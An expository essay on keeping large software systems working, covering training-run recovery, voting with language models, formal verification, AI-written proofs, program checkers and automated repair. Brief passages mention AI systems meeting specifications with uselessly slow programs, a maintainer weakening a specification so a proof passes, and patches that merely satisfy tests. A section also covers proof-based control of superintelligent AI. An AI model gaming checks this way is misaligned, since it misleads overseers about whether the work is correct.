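Training a large AI model is a demanding test of recovery, because thousands of processors must work in step and one failure usually stops them all. The software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current model, so that training doesn't have to start over after a failure.

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a 54-day stretch of the training had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. That is about one unexpected interruption every three hours, but only one per GPU in nearly six years. Automation handled almost all of them, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

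Earlier, smaller runs were also interrupted often. Meta's training of its OPT model on 992 GPUs was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). The failure rate depends on the equipment as well as the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs with 1,024 GPUs, which is only about three times as long as for Llama 3, which used 16 times as many GPUs.

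More recent reports describe smaller runs with less automation. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs that had hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare machines, swapped one in whenever another failed, and restarted training from the latest checkpoint. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of models trained on a new computing cluster, where someone had to resubmit the job by hand after each interruption. It adds that standard scheduling software can remove much of that work. The amount of human labour needed for recovery thus depends a good deal on how much effort the owners have put into automating it.

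Llama 3's training run is strong evidence that not every failure of a large system needs a person to fix it. Unlike Lanier's superintelligent robots, which had to beg someone to reboot them, Meta's training software mostly rebooted itself. But the conditions were favourable, because a checkpoint is a clearly defined good state, losing a few minutes of work does little harm, and no customers are waiting for an answer. Besides making the three significant interventions, people also wrote the automation and presumably replaced the broken parts.

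Failures that don't stop the program are harder to handle. A single slow GPU in the Llama 3 training run could hold up thousands of others, and it often appeared to be working normally except for slow communication. Restarting doesn't help until a person or program has identified which machine to remove.

### A million steps without an error

Language models make random mistakes much as von Neumann's gates do, so voting should help them too. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to solve the whole puzzle at once did well with up to five or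 six disks but failed almost completely with more.

Meyerson and colleagues sent the model a separate request for every move. Each request contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, they sampled replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. They discarded replies that were very long or in the wrong format, since these tended to come from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong.

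Let p be the chance that a single reply is correct, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair of sequences, so the vote gets a step right with probability

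pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The chance of getting all s steps right is this number raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, it comes out as follows:

| Lead required (k) | Model errs once in 1,000 replies | Model errs once in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 | 35% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 98.9% |

The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the model errs once in 1,000 replies, raising k by one allows a task about 1,000 times longer at the same overall reliability. In the experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, made all of the million-odd moves correctly with k = 3.

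The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every step is equally hard. These assumptions were only roughly true. The first two replies were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of such cases. One step, number 10,241, took 18 votes. In the sample of wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues published for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. Like the students' mistake with cosines, this error seemed to arise from the position itself.

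The vote eventually got that step right because the correct answer was still the most common one. If the model had been right only 40 percent of the time and its wrong replies had all agreed, a vote with k = 3 would have produced the right answer 23 percent of the time. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. In a chain of a million dependent steps, a single step where the most common answer is wrong can ruin the result.

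The puzzle is favourable in other ways. Every request includes a correct strategy, so each step only applies a simple rule. The computer can check whether two replies match exactly. The positions of 20 disks fit in a line of text, so each step passes on everything the next one needs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows why this matters. Over a million steps, the chance of losing needed information at each handoff must be around one in a million or less, however good the voting is. If it were one in 10,000, the chance of finishing without an error would be less than 1 in 10⁴³. Most real work depends on context that nobody can write down so completely.

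*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-step result as an example of the general principle that dividing a task and cross-checking the parts can keep errors from building up. Its mathematics does not cover ordinary debate between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle perfectly. They wanted to test whether models can reliably carry out a known plan, and they left the harder problem of finding the plan for later. In a preliminary experiment, they had the model divide up multiplication problems by itself and vote on how to divide them. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

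Some maintenance, such as installing the same update on a million servers, resembles the puzzle because it is a long series of small, known steps. Voting could make that work very reliable. But nobody has a list of steps for diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, and the most popular explanation may well be wrong. A majority vote would probably have rejected the second reset that Oxide's network card needed, and the engineers knew it was right only because it worked when they tried it. For such problems, a maintainer needs a way to test its ideas more than it needs additional votes.

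## Formal verification

Voting and restarting help a system survive faults, but they don't remove faults in its design. Another reply to the fourth premise is to prove that a program has no faults of a certain kind. In *formal verification*, a person or another program writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its *specification*, and a computer checks the proof. The specification states exactly what the program must do. A verified program never needs repairs for the faults that the proof rules out.

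### Proving that a sorting routine works

A sorting routine takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order. One of the simplest builds up an ordered list by inserting one number at a time. It has two rules for inserting a number x into a list that is already in order:

- If the list is empty, return a list that contains only x.
- Otherwise, compare x with the first number, y. If x is no larger than y, put x at the front. If x is larger, leave y at the front and insert x into the rest of the list by the same rules.

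To sort a list, the routine sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and inserts the first number into the result. It returns an empty list unchanged.

An adequate specification for a program that sorts numbers requires that the output is in order and that every number occurs in it exactly as often as in the input. The obvious specification, that the output is in order, is too weak because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Also requiring the output to be as long as the input still allows a program that returns only zeros. Adding that the output must contain every value in the input and no others still allows a program that turns 3, 3, 5 into 3, 5, 5.

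The routine meets this specification if inserting x into an ordered list always gives an ordered list with the same numbers plus x. Both rules add x once and drop nothing, so the numbers are right. For the order, there are three cases:

1. The list is empty. A list with one number is in order.
2. x is no larger than y. Since y is no larger than anything after it, neither is x, so x belongs at the front.
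3. x is larger than y. Assume that insertion works for shorter lists. Then inserting x into the rest gives an ordered list, and y is no larger than any number in it, so y belongs at the front.

The third case relies on the insertion working for a list one number shorter, which relies on it working for a still shorter list, and so on down to the empty list. This method, called induction, also shows that the whole routine works, because the routine sorts a shorter list and then inserts one number.

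This proof covers lists of every length. Testing could not do that, because there are about 10⁹⁶ possible lists of just ten 32-bit numbers.

So that a computer can check a proof, its author writes it in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle. A *proof checker* then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by a permitted rule. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions one with 300 lines of code.

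Even the better specification doesn't limit how long the program can take. A program that tried every possible order of the numbers until it found the right one would meet the specification, but sorting 20 numbers could take it 77 years at a billion orders per second. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that they added instructions about speed because AI systems sometimes satisfy test specifications with impractically slow programs like this.

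### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. It holds that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property. This seems to rule out proofs about programs.

Suppose a program D could decide whether any given program sorts correctly. Take any program P and build a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its input with the routine above. The new program sorts correctly if and only if P stops, so running D on it would determine whether P stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, so D cannot exist.

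The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent a proof about a particular program, such as the sorting routine. Engineers can choose to write programs that they know how to prove correct, and a checker can reject any program that comes without a proof, including some that are correct.

Programmers occasionally run into the limit. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a set of 161 programming tasks called CLEVER and found two that depended on unsolved mathematical problems. One involves the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Nobody knows whether the sequence always reaches 1, so nobody can prove that a program that follows it until it reaches 1 will always finish.

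More often, the way a program is written makes its proof easier or harder. Li and colleagues compare two ways of finding the largest number in a list. One program takes the larger of the first number and the maximum of the rest, so a proof can follow the same steps. The other goes through the list and stores the largest number so far. It gives the same answer, but its proof needs an extra statement that isn't in the specification, about what happens from any starting value.

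A program may be much harder to verify if it was written or trained without proof in mind. This matters for a superintelligent program built from neural networks, whose weights come from training.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*. An operating system's kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault there can damage everything else. A microkernel is a very small kernel that runs device drivers as ordinary programs. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when a team in Australia finished its main proof in July 2009.

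In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of an operating system kernel behaves exactly as its specification describes. If their assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no program running on it can take it over with a malformed request. The 200,000-line proof would fill an estimated 3,500 printed pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It covered 7,500 lines of the C code but left out 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code.

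The team designed the kernel to make this possible. It runs on one processor and mostly ignores interruptions from devices while it is working, because programs whose parts run at the same time are much harder to reason about. The team also limited the use of data that many parts of the kernel can change. Even so, an optimised version passed a message in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a similar kernel.

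Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and research. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take 6 person-years. At that rate, a proof for a kernel of 20 million lines, such as Linux, would take about 14,000 person-years even if the effort grew only in proportion to size. It would probably grow faster, since each new part has to preserve what the team has already proved about the others.

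Tests and student projects had uncovered 16 faults in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. An earlier stage of the proof led to about 500 changes in the more abstract descriptions of the kernel, about half of which concerned faults in the design or algorithms. Proof can therefore improve a specification as well as code, because trying to show that two descriptions agree exposes many of the differences between them.

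Klein and colleagues wrote that after the proof, developers no longer have to repair faults in the implementation, which is otherwise a frequent kind of change. This contradicts the maintenance argument's first premise in the case of a small but useful program. If developers prove every change before using it, then λ in the earlier formula, the number of faults that changes introduce each month, is zero for the faults that the specification covers.

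Later proofs showed that seL4 can stop one program from altering or reading another's data without permission. These guarantees hold even if the programs running on seL4 are full of faults. A verified kernel could therefore also protect the mechanisms of a fault-tolerant system, for example by keeping a broken program from damaging the supervisor that is supposed to restart it.

### What a proof takes for granted

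The *trusted base* is everything a proof assumes to be right. For the sorting routine, this includes the specification, the proof checker, the compiler that turns the routine into machine code, and the computer that runs it. If one of these is wrong, the routine can fail even if the proof has no mistakes.

Engineers can shrink the trusted base. CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In a 2011 study quoted on seL4's page about its proofs, Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They found faults in the middle stages of every tested compiler except CompCert. CompCert was also the only one for which Csmith couldn't find a program that compiled into wrong machine code, after about six years of processor time.

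This is strong evidence that proof prevents faults in practice, because the testers tried hard to find faults and the same method found them in every other compiler they tested. But the result about wrong machine code applied to a version still under development in early 2011, and random programs may not resemble the programs people write.

The seL4 team used automated tools to prove that the machine code its compiler had produced for seL4 matched the C code, rather than proving that the compiler always works. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the compiler therefore no longer had to be trusted, although the start-up code, hand-written assembly, cache management and hardware still did.

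According to seL4's page, nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. Such a departure is impossible if the proof and its assumptions are right, so the record is mainly evidence that the proof tools and the mathematical description of C work. The defects the team did find over the same period were small and in the trusted base. They affected every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including start-up code and assumptions about compilers and hardware.

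This is a serious limitation for large systems, because most verified components have to work with unverified ones. But if 10,000 verified lines need no repairs, maintainers can concentrate on the rest.

A proof does not catch errors in the specification. In their 2009 report, Klein and colleagues concede that an implementation proof shows only that the program has the same bugs as its specification, but they point out that the specification is about a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about. They could also prove that the specification has desirable properties, such as preventing unauthorised access.

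The Boeing 787's generator software shows how this can go wrong. An attempt to prove that the software works for any length of time would have failed because of the counter's limit. But someone might have proved that it works for flights of up to 20 hours by assuming that the control unit restarts before every flight. Airlines that routinely left the power on between flights would then have violated an assumption in the trusted base.

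### Keeping proofs up to date

When programmers change a verified program, its old proof may no longer apply. The seL4 kernel team automatically runs a proof checker after each change to find the parts of the proof that no longer work, and somebody has to repair them. By 2014 the team had kept the proofs current through almost a decade of changes to the kernel, and the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

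The two reports on seL4 describe how much work several changes required:

| Change to seL4 | Writing the change | Updating the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New operation that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than a week |
| New page tables, interrupts and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 years |
| New kind of single-use permission to reply to a message | Not reported | About 1 year |

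(The times are for one person.)

The permission to reply affected less than 5 percent of the code, but updating the proof took 17 percent of the original proof effort. The change broke assumptions about how the kernel creates and deletes permissions, and many other parts of the proof relied on those assumptions. The maintenance argument's second premise, that software becomes harder to change as more depends on it, therefore applies to proofs too. A proof can also make the program itself harder to change, since programmers must preserve the proven properties even if no user has ever relied on them.

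But a proof checker immediately rejects a bad repair, whereas a bad repair to ordinary code can go unnoticed for years, as the memory leak in Linux did for 19. So a maintainer that makes many mistakes can keep trying and lose only time. The main danger is that the maintainer weakens the specification to make the proof work, which the checker would accept. Somebody must therefore protect the specification from such changes, or at least review them.

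### AI-written proofs

AI systems are well suited to repeated attempts with immediate feedback, and their results in formal verification have improved quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested how often language models could write a program and its proof from a given specification. In September 2025 the success rate was 82.2 percent in Dafny, which leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver. It was 44.2 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8 percent in Lean. *AlgoVeri* (2026) later tested models on the same classic algorithms in all three languages and also found Dafny the easiest.

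Lean is harder but relies on a smaller trusted base. Several groups have tested AI systems on Verina, a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an early result for OpenAI's o3 model. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives the combined result of nine models from the vericoding benchmark. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that combines an automatic solver with a language model. Li and colleagues had their system plan the program and proof together.

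| Published | AI system | Verina tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3 | 4.9% |
| September 2025 | Nine models (a task counts if any of them solved it) | 25.4% |
| March 2026 | WybeCoder, with a small budget | 55% |
| August 2026 | Li and colleagues' system, with GPT-5.5 | 77.2% |

The tests differed in important ways. Li and colleagues allowed up to $30 and three hours per task, while the vericoding benchmark showed models the state of their proof only five times per task. WybeCoder also wrote programs in a different style and got credit for proving that a task was impossible. Some of the improvement therefore comes from more effort, but a rise from 5 to 77 percent is too large to dismiss.

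Li and colleagues also built harder tasks from 108 real software libraries, in which several functions have to work together. In one, a program must store settings and return the right one when two conflict. The best result on these tasks was 22.2 percent. Proofs of large programs would need many such functions to work together, so the Verina results are a poor guide to how soon AI could verify an operating system.

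#### Who checks the specification?

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, mistakes in specifications matter more. In Sosso and colleagues' audit, AI systems identified faults in 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every one. Many came from small logical mistakes. In 15 tasks, the specification used "P and Q" where it needed "if P, then Q". For example, "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number" is false for an empty list, so no program can satisfy it for every list. The correct form is "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number".

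Trying to write a verified program exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. In most of the other cases, the AI systems wrote programs that provably met the wrong specification. Comparing the reference specifications with ones that the AI systems wrote independently from the same descriptions exposed far more of the flawed ones. The best system eventually wrote a seemingly valid specification, a program and a proof for 96.2 percent of the possible tasks. However, it was mainly the AI systems that judged whether the specifications were valid, with some human inspection.

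A high success rate can also hide specifications that require almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method for generating Python programs by way of Dafny. The checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs on one set of tasks, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs did not state what their result should be. The checker had confirmed basic properties, such as that the programs finish. Only 1.9 percent had a proof tied to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report success, not the method, which never required programs to state their intended results.

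Their own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8 percent on another. They illustrate the danger with a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer be at least zero, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 still passes.

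Testing specifications on deliberately broken programs can reveal which ones are weak. Li and colleagues changed the behaviour of the original libraries, and their specifications rejected the altered versions 98.6 percent of the time. For the sorting routine, such a test would include a program that returns an empty list, which the specification "the output is in order" would wrongly accept. AI can do this kind of testing too, but the testing can only reveal mistakes that at least one of the broken programs exposes.

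#### Industrial projects

AI-written proofs now also cover larger programs. In a 2026 talk, the Lean team described a general-purpose AI that, by itself, converted zlib, a widely used data-compression library, into Lean. The Lean version passed the existing tests, and the AI proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original.

A program that doesn't compress anything would also satisfy this theorem, since it returns the original data, so the theorem alone does not establish that the output is smaller or that other programs can read it. The tests presumably covered both. The proof complements the tests by checking one important property for all data, while the tests check a few examples of what users want.

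The talk also described work with more human involvement:

- Amazon uses a verified program to add random noise to statistics, which protects the privacy of the people in the data. Its proof has more than 12,000 lines.
- Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptography library in Rust and verifying the code as its engineers write it. One of the people involved said they verify code faster than they can write it.
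- A researcher used Claude to help verify a component of Move, a language for financial contracts. The work took 27 days instead of an estimated five to six months. Claude handled routine steps and proof repair, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

These are the Lean team's own examples, and a talk about a product is likely to leave out the failures. But the Move project is direct evidence about maintenance, because the AI also repaired proofs after changes. It suggests that the years of work in the seL4 table may be a poor guide to how much work verification will take in the future.

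### Provably safe AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to use verification to control AI systems that are far more capable than people. They argue that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. If powerful computers and machines were built to act only with a proof of safety, people would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

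Under this proposal, AI systems first discover useful knowledge and methods, which AI then turns into ordinary code with a proof that the code meets a specification. Secure hardware checks the proof before running the code, and similar checks control dangerous equipment, such as machines that make DNA. AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people control the specification.

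Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of this code will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. They hope that researchers, helped by AI, will learn to extract the knowledge stored in a network and rewrite it as ordinary code. This step was an aspiration in 2023, and the rest of the plan depends heavily on it. If much of what makes a system intelligent cannot be written as manageable code, the verified version would be safer but much less capable.

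They add that if no proof of safety exists, there must be a way to violate safety, because a computer has only finitely many states. But a proof that exists in principle may be too long for anyone to find, and a system may be unsafe because of something the mathematical model leaves out.

#### Can anyone specify harm?

The main objection is that nobody can state exactly what counts as harm in the physical world, or confirm that a model of the world is complete enough. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything dangerous to people would require a model that predicts what every possible sequence could do in a human body. Engineers could instead require the machine to reject sequences on a list of known threats, and prove that it does. But someone could then design a dangerous sequence that is not on the list, and the machine could make it while still meeting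 its specification.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, makes a related proposal based on a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the proposal goes far beyond the models structural engineers use for bridges and buildings. An engineer calculates whether a bridge can carry certain loads and adds a margin for error, which is much less than proving that the bridge will never hurt anyone.

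In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of the testing tool Hypothesis distinguishes four things, namely the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. He sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. Verification closes the gap between program and specification, and seL4 is evidence that it can do this very well, but the objection concerns the other gaps.

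Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that shows why a model of hardware may be incomplete. An attacker hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges it, and once it is full, the attacker can get into the system. A model that treats the chip as ones and zeros leaves out electric charge, so a proof based on it would not reveal the attack.

They answer that people can start with problems that are much easier to specify than harm, such as preventing anyone from entering a computer without valid credentials. For physical devices, researchers could calculate how far a model might differ from reality and allow for the error. Several sensors could check each other, and secure chips could erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. Protected factories and hardware that is easy to inspect could prevent attacks like the one with the capacitor. They also argue that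 other approaches to AI safety offer no guarantee, so even a very expensive guarantee would be worth building.

The answer about easier problems is convincing, because computer security has many requirements that people can state exactly. The physical measures would help too, but they don't remove the assumption, because engineers would need a complete description of the physically possible attacks to prove that sensors detect all of them. Tegmark and Omohundro list several of these measures as open research problems. The UK research agency ARIA still funds work in this area, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes both long-term research on AI-enabled formal methods and the use of current tools on practical problems.

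Answering the maintenance argument does not require a proof that an AI is harmless. A program could stay in working order if it could verify the parts that keep it running, such as its kernel and the code that saves and restores checkpoints, and these are much easier to specify than harm. Proofs about its own successors raise further difficulties. Tegmark and Omohundro leave the specification to people so that people stay in control, which does not show that a machine couldn't write one. But a machine would have the same trouble as people with requirements that are hard to state, and it could not use a proof to find faults in judgements for which it has no exact standard.

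## Programs that check and repair themselves

A program that does the same calculation twice and compares the results can catch a temporary hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, but not a fault in its own code, because the code makes the same mistake both times. To correct itself, a program needs a standard of correctness that doesn't share the fault it is looking for. Formal verification uses a specification as this standard and checks the code against it before the program runs. A program can also check each answer as it produces it, and checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it.

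### Checking answers

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from their product. The check must also confirm that both factors are prime, because 1 × 8,051 gives the right product too, but there are fast methods for doing this.

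The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of *program checkers* in the late 1980s. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives Blum's definition. A checker takes a program and one input, may run the program on other inputs too, and outputs "correct" or "buggy". With high probability, it must output "correct" if the program is right on every input and "buggy" if the program is wrong on the given input. It may output either if the program is right on the given input but wrong on others.

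A useful checker has to be much faster than any program that solves the problem. A slower checker could meet the definition above by running a correct program for the same problem and comparing the answers, but anybody who had a program they knew to be correct wouldn't need the checker. A second program of unknown quality may contain the same mistake as the first. Warmbrand (2003) points out in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that the speed requirement also makes any faults in the checker less likely to match the program's, because a checker that fast must be doing something different from computing the answer.

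UC Davis' *Lecture 10* describes a checker for programs that multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the standard method. Faster methods have more complicated code, which is more likely to contain faults. To check a program's answer S, the checker picks a random column r and compares S times r with A times (B times r). This requires only three multiplications of a table by a column, each taking about a million steps.

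Suppose the numbers in r are all 0 or 1, and one entry of S is wrong. One number in r multiplies that entry. Switching it from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results in that row, whatever the other numbers in r are. The results can therefore match in that row for at most one of the two settings, so each check catches the mistake at least half the time. Twenty checks miss it less than once in a million, and together they take about 60 million steps instead of a billion.

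Kompella and Adleman note that a checker tests the whole computation, including the hardware and operating system, which are usually assumed to work correctly in a proof about a program. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to get some divisions wrong. When its answer for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 was multiplied by 3,145,727, the result was about 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. A check that did this multiplication and allowed for ordinary rounding would have caught the error immediately. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, proposed building such checks into hardware and software so that systems would monitor themselves as they ran.

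Checking a program's output can be too slow in practice even when it is fast in theory. Deavours (1995), in *Implementing a Program Checker for Linked Lists*, built a checker for the Unix sorting program. It confirmed that the output was in order and used random fingerprints of the lines to test whether they were the same lines as in the input. Sorting time grows slightly faster than the number of lines, while checking time grows only in proportion to it, so checking must be faster than sorting for large enough inputs. At practical sizes it was far slower. The sorting program could sort 100,000 lines in about 13 seconds, but at the speed Deavours measured, checking them with a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a mistake would have taken about two days. The method was slow partly because it was designed to use very little memory, and Deavours suggested that a checker with more memory might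 be more practical.

### Getting right answers from a faulty program

A checker can reject a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found that for some problems, a program that is usually right can be used to correct its own mistakes.

Their simplest case is a *linear* function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Suppose a program P is meant to compute f(x), the last two digits of 7x, and that all additions and subtractions also keep only the last two digits. P is wrong on 5 of the 100 possible inputs, including 12, for which it returns 80 instead of 84. Running P on 12 again gives 80 again. But since f is linear, f(12) = f(12 + r) − f(r) for any r, so the corrector can choose r at random, run P on 12 + r and r, and subtract the results.

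| Random r | P(12 + r) | P(r) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | P(42) = 94 | 10 | 84 |
| 95 | P(7) = 49 | 65 | 84 |
| 58 | P(70) = 90 | 16 (should be 06) | 74 |

The third trial fails because 58 is another input that P gets wrong. Since r is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so is 12 + r. P has a 5 percent chance of being wrong on r and the same chance on 12 + r, so the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 10 percent. If the corrector makes 11 trials and takes the most common result, the right answer fails to get a majority about 3 times in 10,000. With 21 trials, this happens about once in 700,000.

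This is majority voting, but each vote comes from asking P different questions. Three copies of P would all return 80 for 12, so a vote among them would not correct the error. The corrector's trials are independent because it chooses each r separately, so the method doesn't assume that different programmers make different mistakes. It does require that P's answer to a question not depend on earlier questions, and that P be wrong on less than a quarter of its inputs, so that each trial is more likely to be right than wrong.

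Before relying on the corrector, someone has to check that P is mostly right. The *self-tester* does this with P's own answers. It picks random pairs of numbers and tests whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). A program that multiplied by 8 would always pass this test, because multiplying by 8 is linear too. So the tester also picks random numbers z and tests whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7. The 7 is the outside standard in this example, because it has to come from somewhere other than P. This one correct value and the rule of linearity are enough to judge P on all 100 inputs.

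The test takes more work than the correction, but it doesn't have to be repeated for every question. In a version for modular multiplication that Warmbrand describes, a program that is wrong on at least one input in 16 has a 99 percent chance of failing after about 6,900 rounds of the first test and 190 of the second. P is still wrong about 12, but its users get the correct answer, 84. Because P's code never changes, there is no risk that a repair has added a new fault.

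The method works for functions whose value at any input is easy to calculate from values at random inputs. Computer scientists call this property *random self-reducibility*. Examples include multiplying whole numbers, matrices and polynomials, and the modular exponentiation used in cryptography, where a program can split the exponent because aᵇ⁺ᶜ = aᵇ × aᶜ.

Most software has no such structure. Suppose an income tax exempts the first $10,000, takes 20 percent of the next $30,000, and takes 40 percent of the rest. The tax on $50,000 is $10,000, but subtracting the tax on $30,000 from the tax on $80,000 gives $18,000, because the rate on each dollar depends on how much income comes below it. For a spam filter, even the random questions are useless, since almost every random string of characters is gibberish, and knowing how the filter classifies gibberish doesn't help classify a real message.

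Many programs without this structure still allow partial checks. A checker can confirm that a delivery route uses real roads and reaches every address, though it may not be able to tell whether a shorter route exists. Similarly, it is much easier to confirm that a compiler's optimised machine code does the same thing as the original than to find the best optimisation. Partial checks can catch many serious failures, but the program can still make mistakes that they don't cover.

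### Automated program repair

Self-correction in the sense of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld leaves the fault in the code, while *automated program repair* tries to remove it. The basic method is to generate a change to the code, called a *patch*, and run the program's tests. The repair program keeps the patch if all the tests pass, so the tests serve as the standard of correctness.

GenProg, an early system of this kind, borrowed its search method from biological evolution. It made many variants of a faulty program by deleting statements or copying statements from elsewhere in the program. Variants that passed more tests were more likely to be kept and combined with others. GenProg repeated this process until a variant passed every test, including at least one the original had failed.

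*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that the repair program GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 faults for $8 each. The faults came from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, according to SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair* (2012). GenProg did not need a formal specification. squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair* lists infinite loops, buffer overflows and wrong output among the kinds of fault it repaired.

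#### Patches that only satisfy the tests

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the right output for every test. Most of the reported patches were not plausible, and had been accepted because errors in the software that ran the tests let programs with wrong output pass. The overwhelming majority were also incorrect, and most of these amounted to deleting part of what the program did. Some removed useful functions or introduced security vulnerabilities.

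A deletion can pass the tests even when it breaks the program. Suppose a login program crashes when somebody enters a very long password. The tests require that a long password no longer crashes the program and that the right password still works. Deleting the password check satisfies both tests, but now any password works. Nobody had written a test for wrong passwords, perhaps because the original program had always rejected them.

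Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. On a related set of 69 faults, Kali correctly patched two and GenProg one. So GenProg's elaborate search seems to have added little or nothing to what deletion could achieve.

If 95 percent of patches are incorrect, a maintainer that installs all of them has a repair-fault rate of at least 0.95, and clearing 1,000 faults takes at least 20,000 repairs. Human programmers do far better. GenProg searched for patches automatically, but the people who reviewed the patches supplied most of the standard for judging whether they were correct.

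Passing the tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct because wrong patches vastly outnumber right ones. If one candidate in 10,000 is correct and one in 500 is wrong but passes the tests, only one of every 21 passing patches is correct. If better tests let through only one wrong patch per 50,000 candidates, five of every six passing patches are correct. A system can also improve its odds by trying more promising candidates first. Prophet, a later system, learned from earlier human repairs what a good patch tends to look like. For 15 of the same 69 faults, the first patch it found that passed the tests was correct.

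People overfit to tests too. In one comparison, beginners' repairs also failed on tests they had not seen, and automated repair did better than the beginners under the right conditions. But a person can usually ask what the program is for, while GenProg had only the test results.

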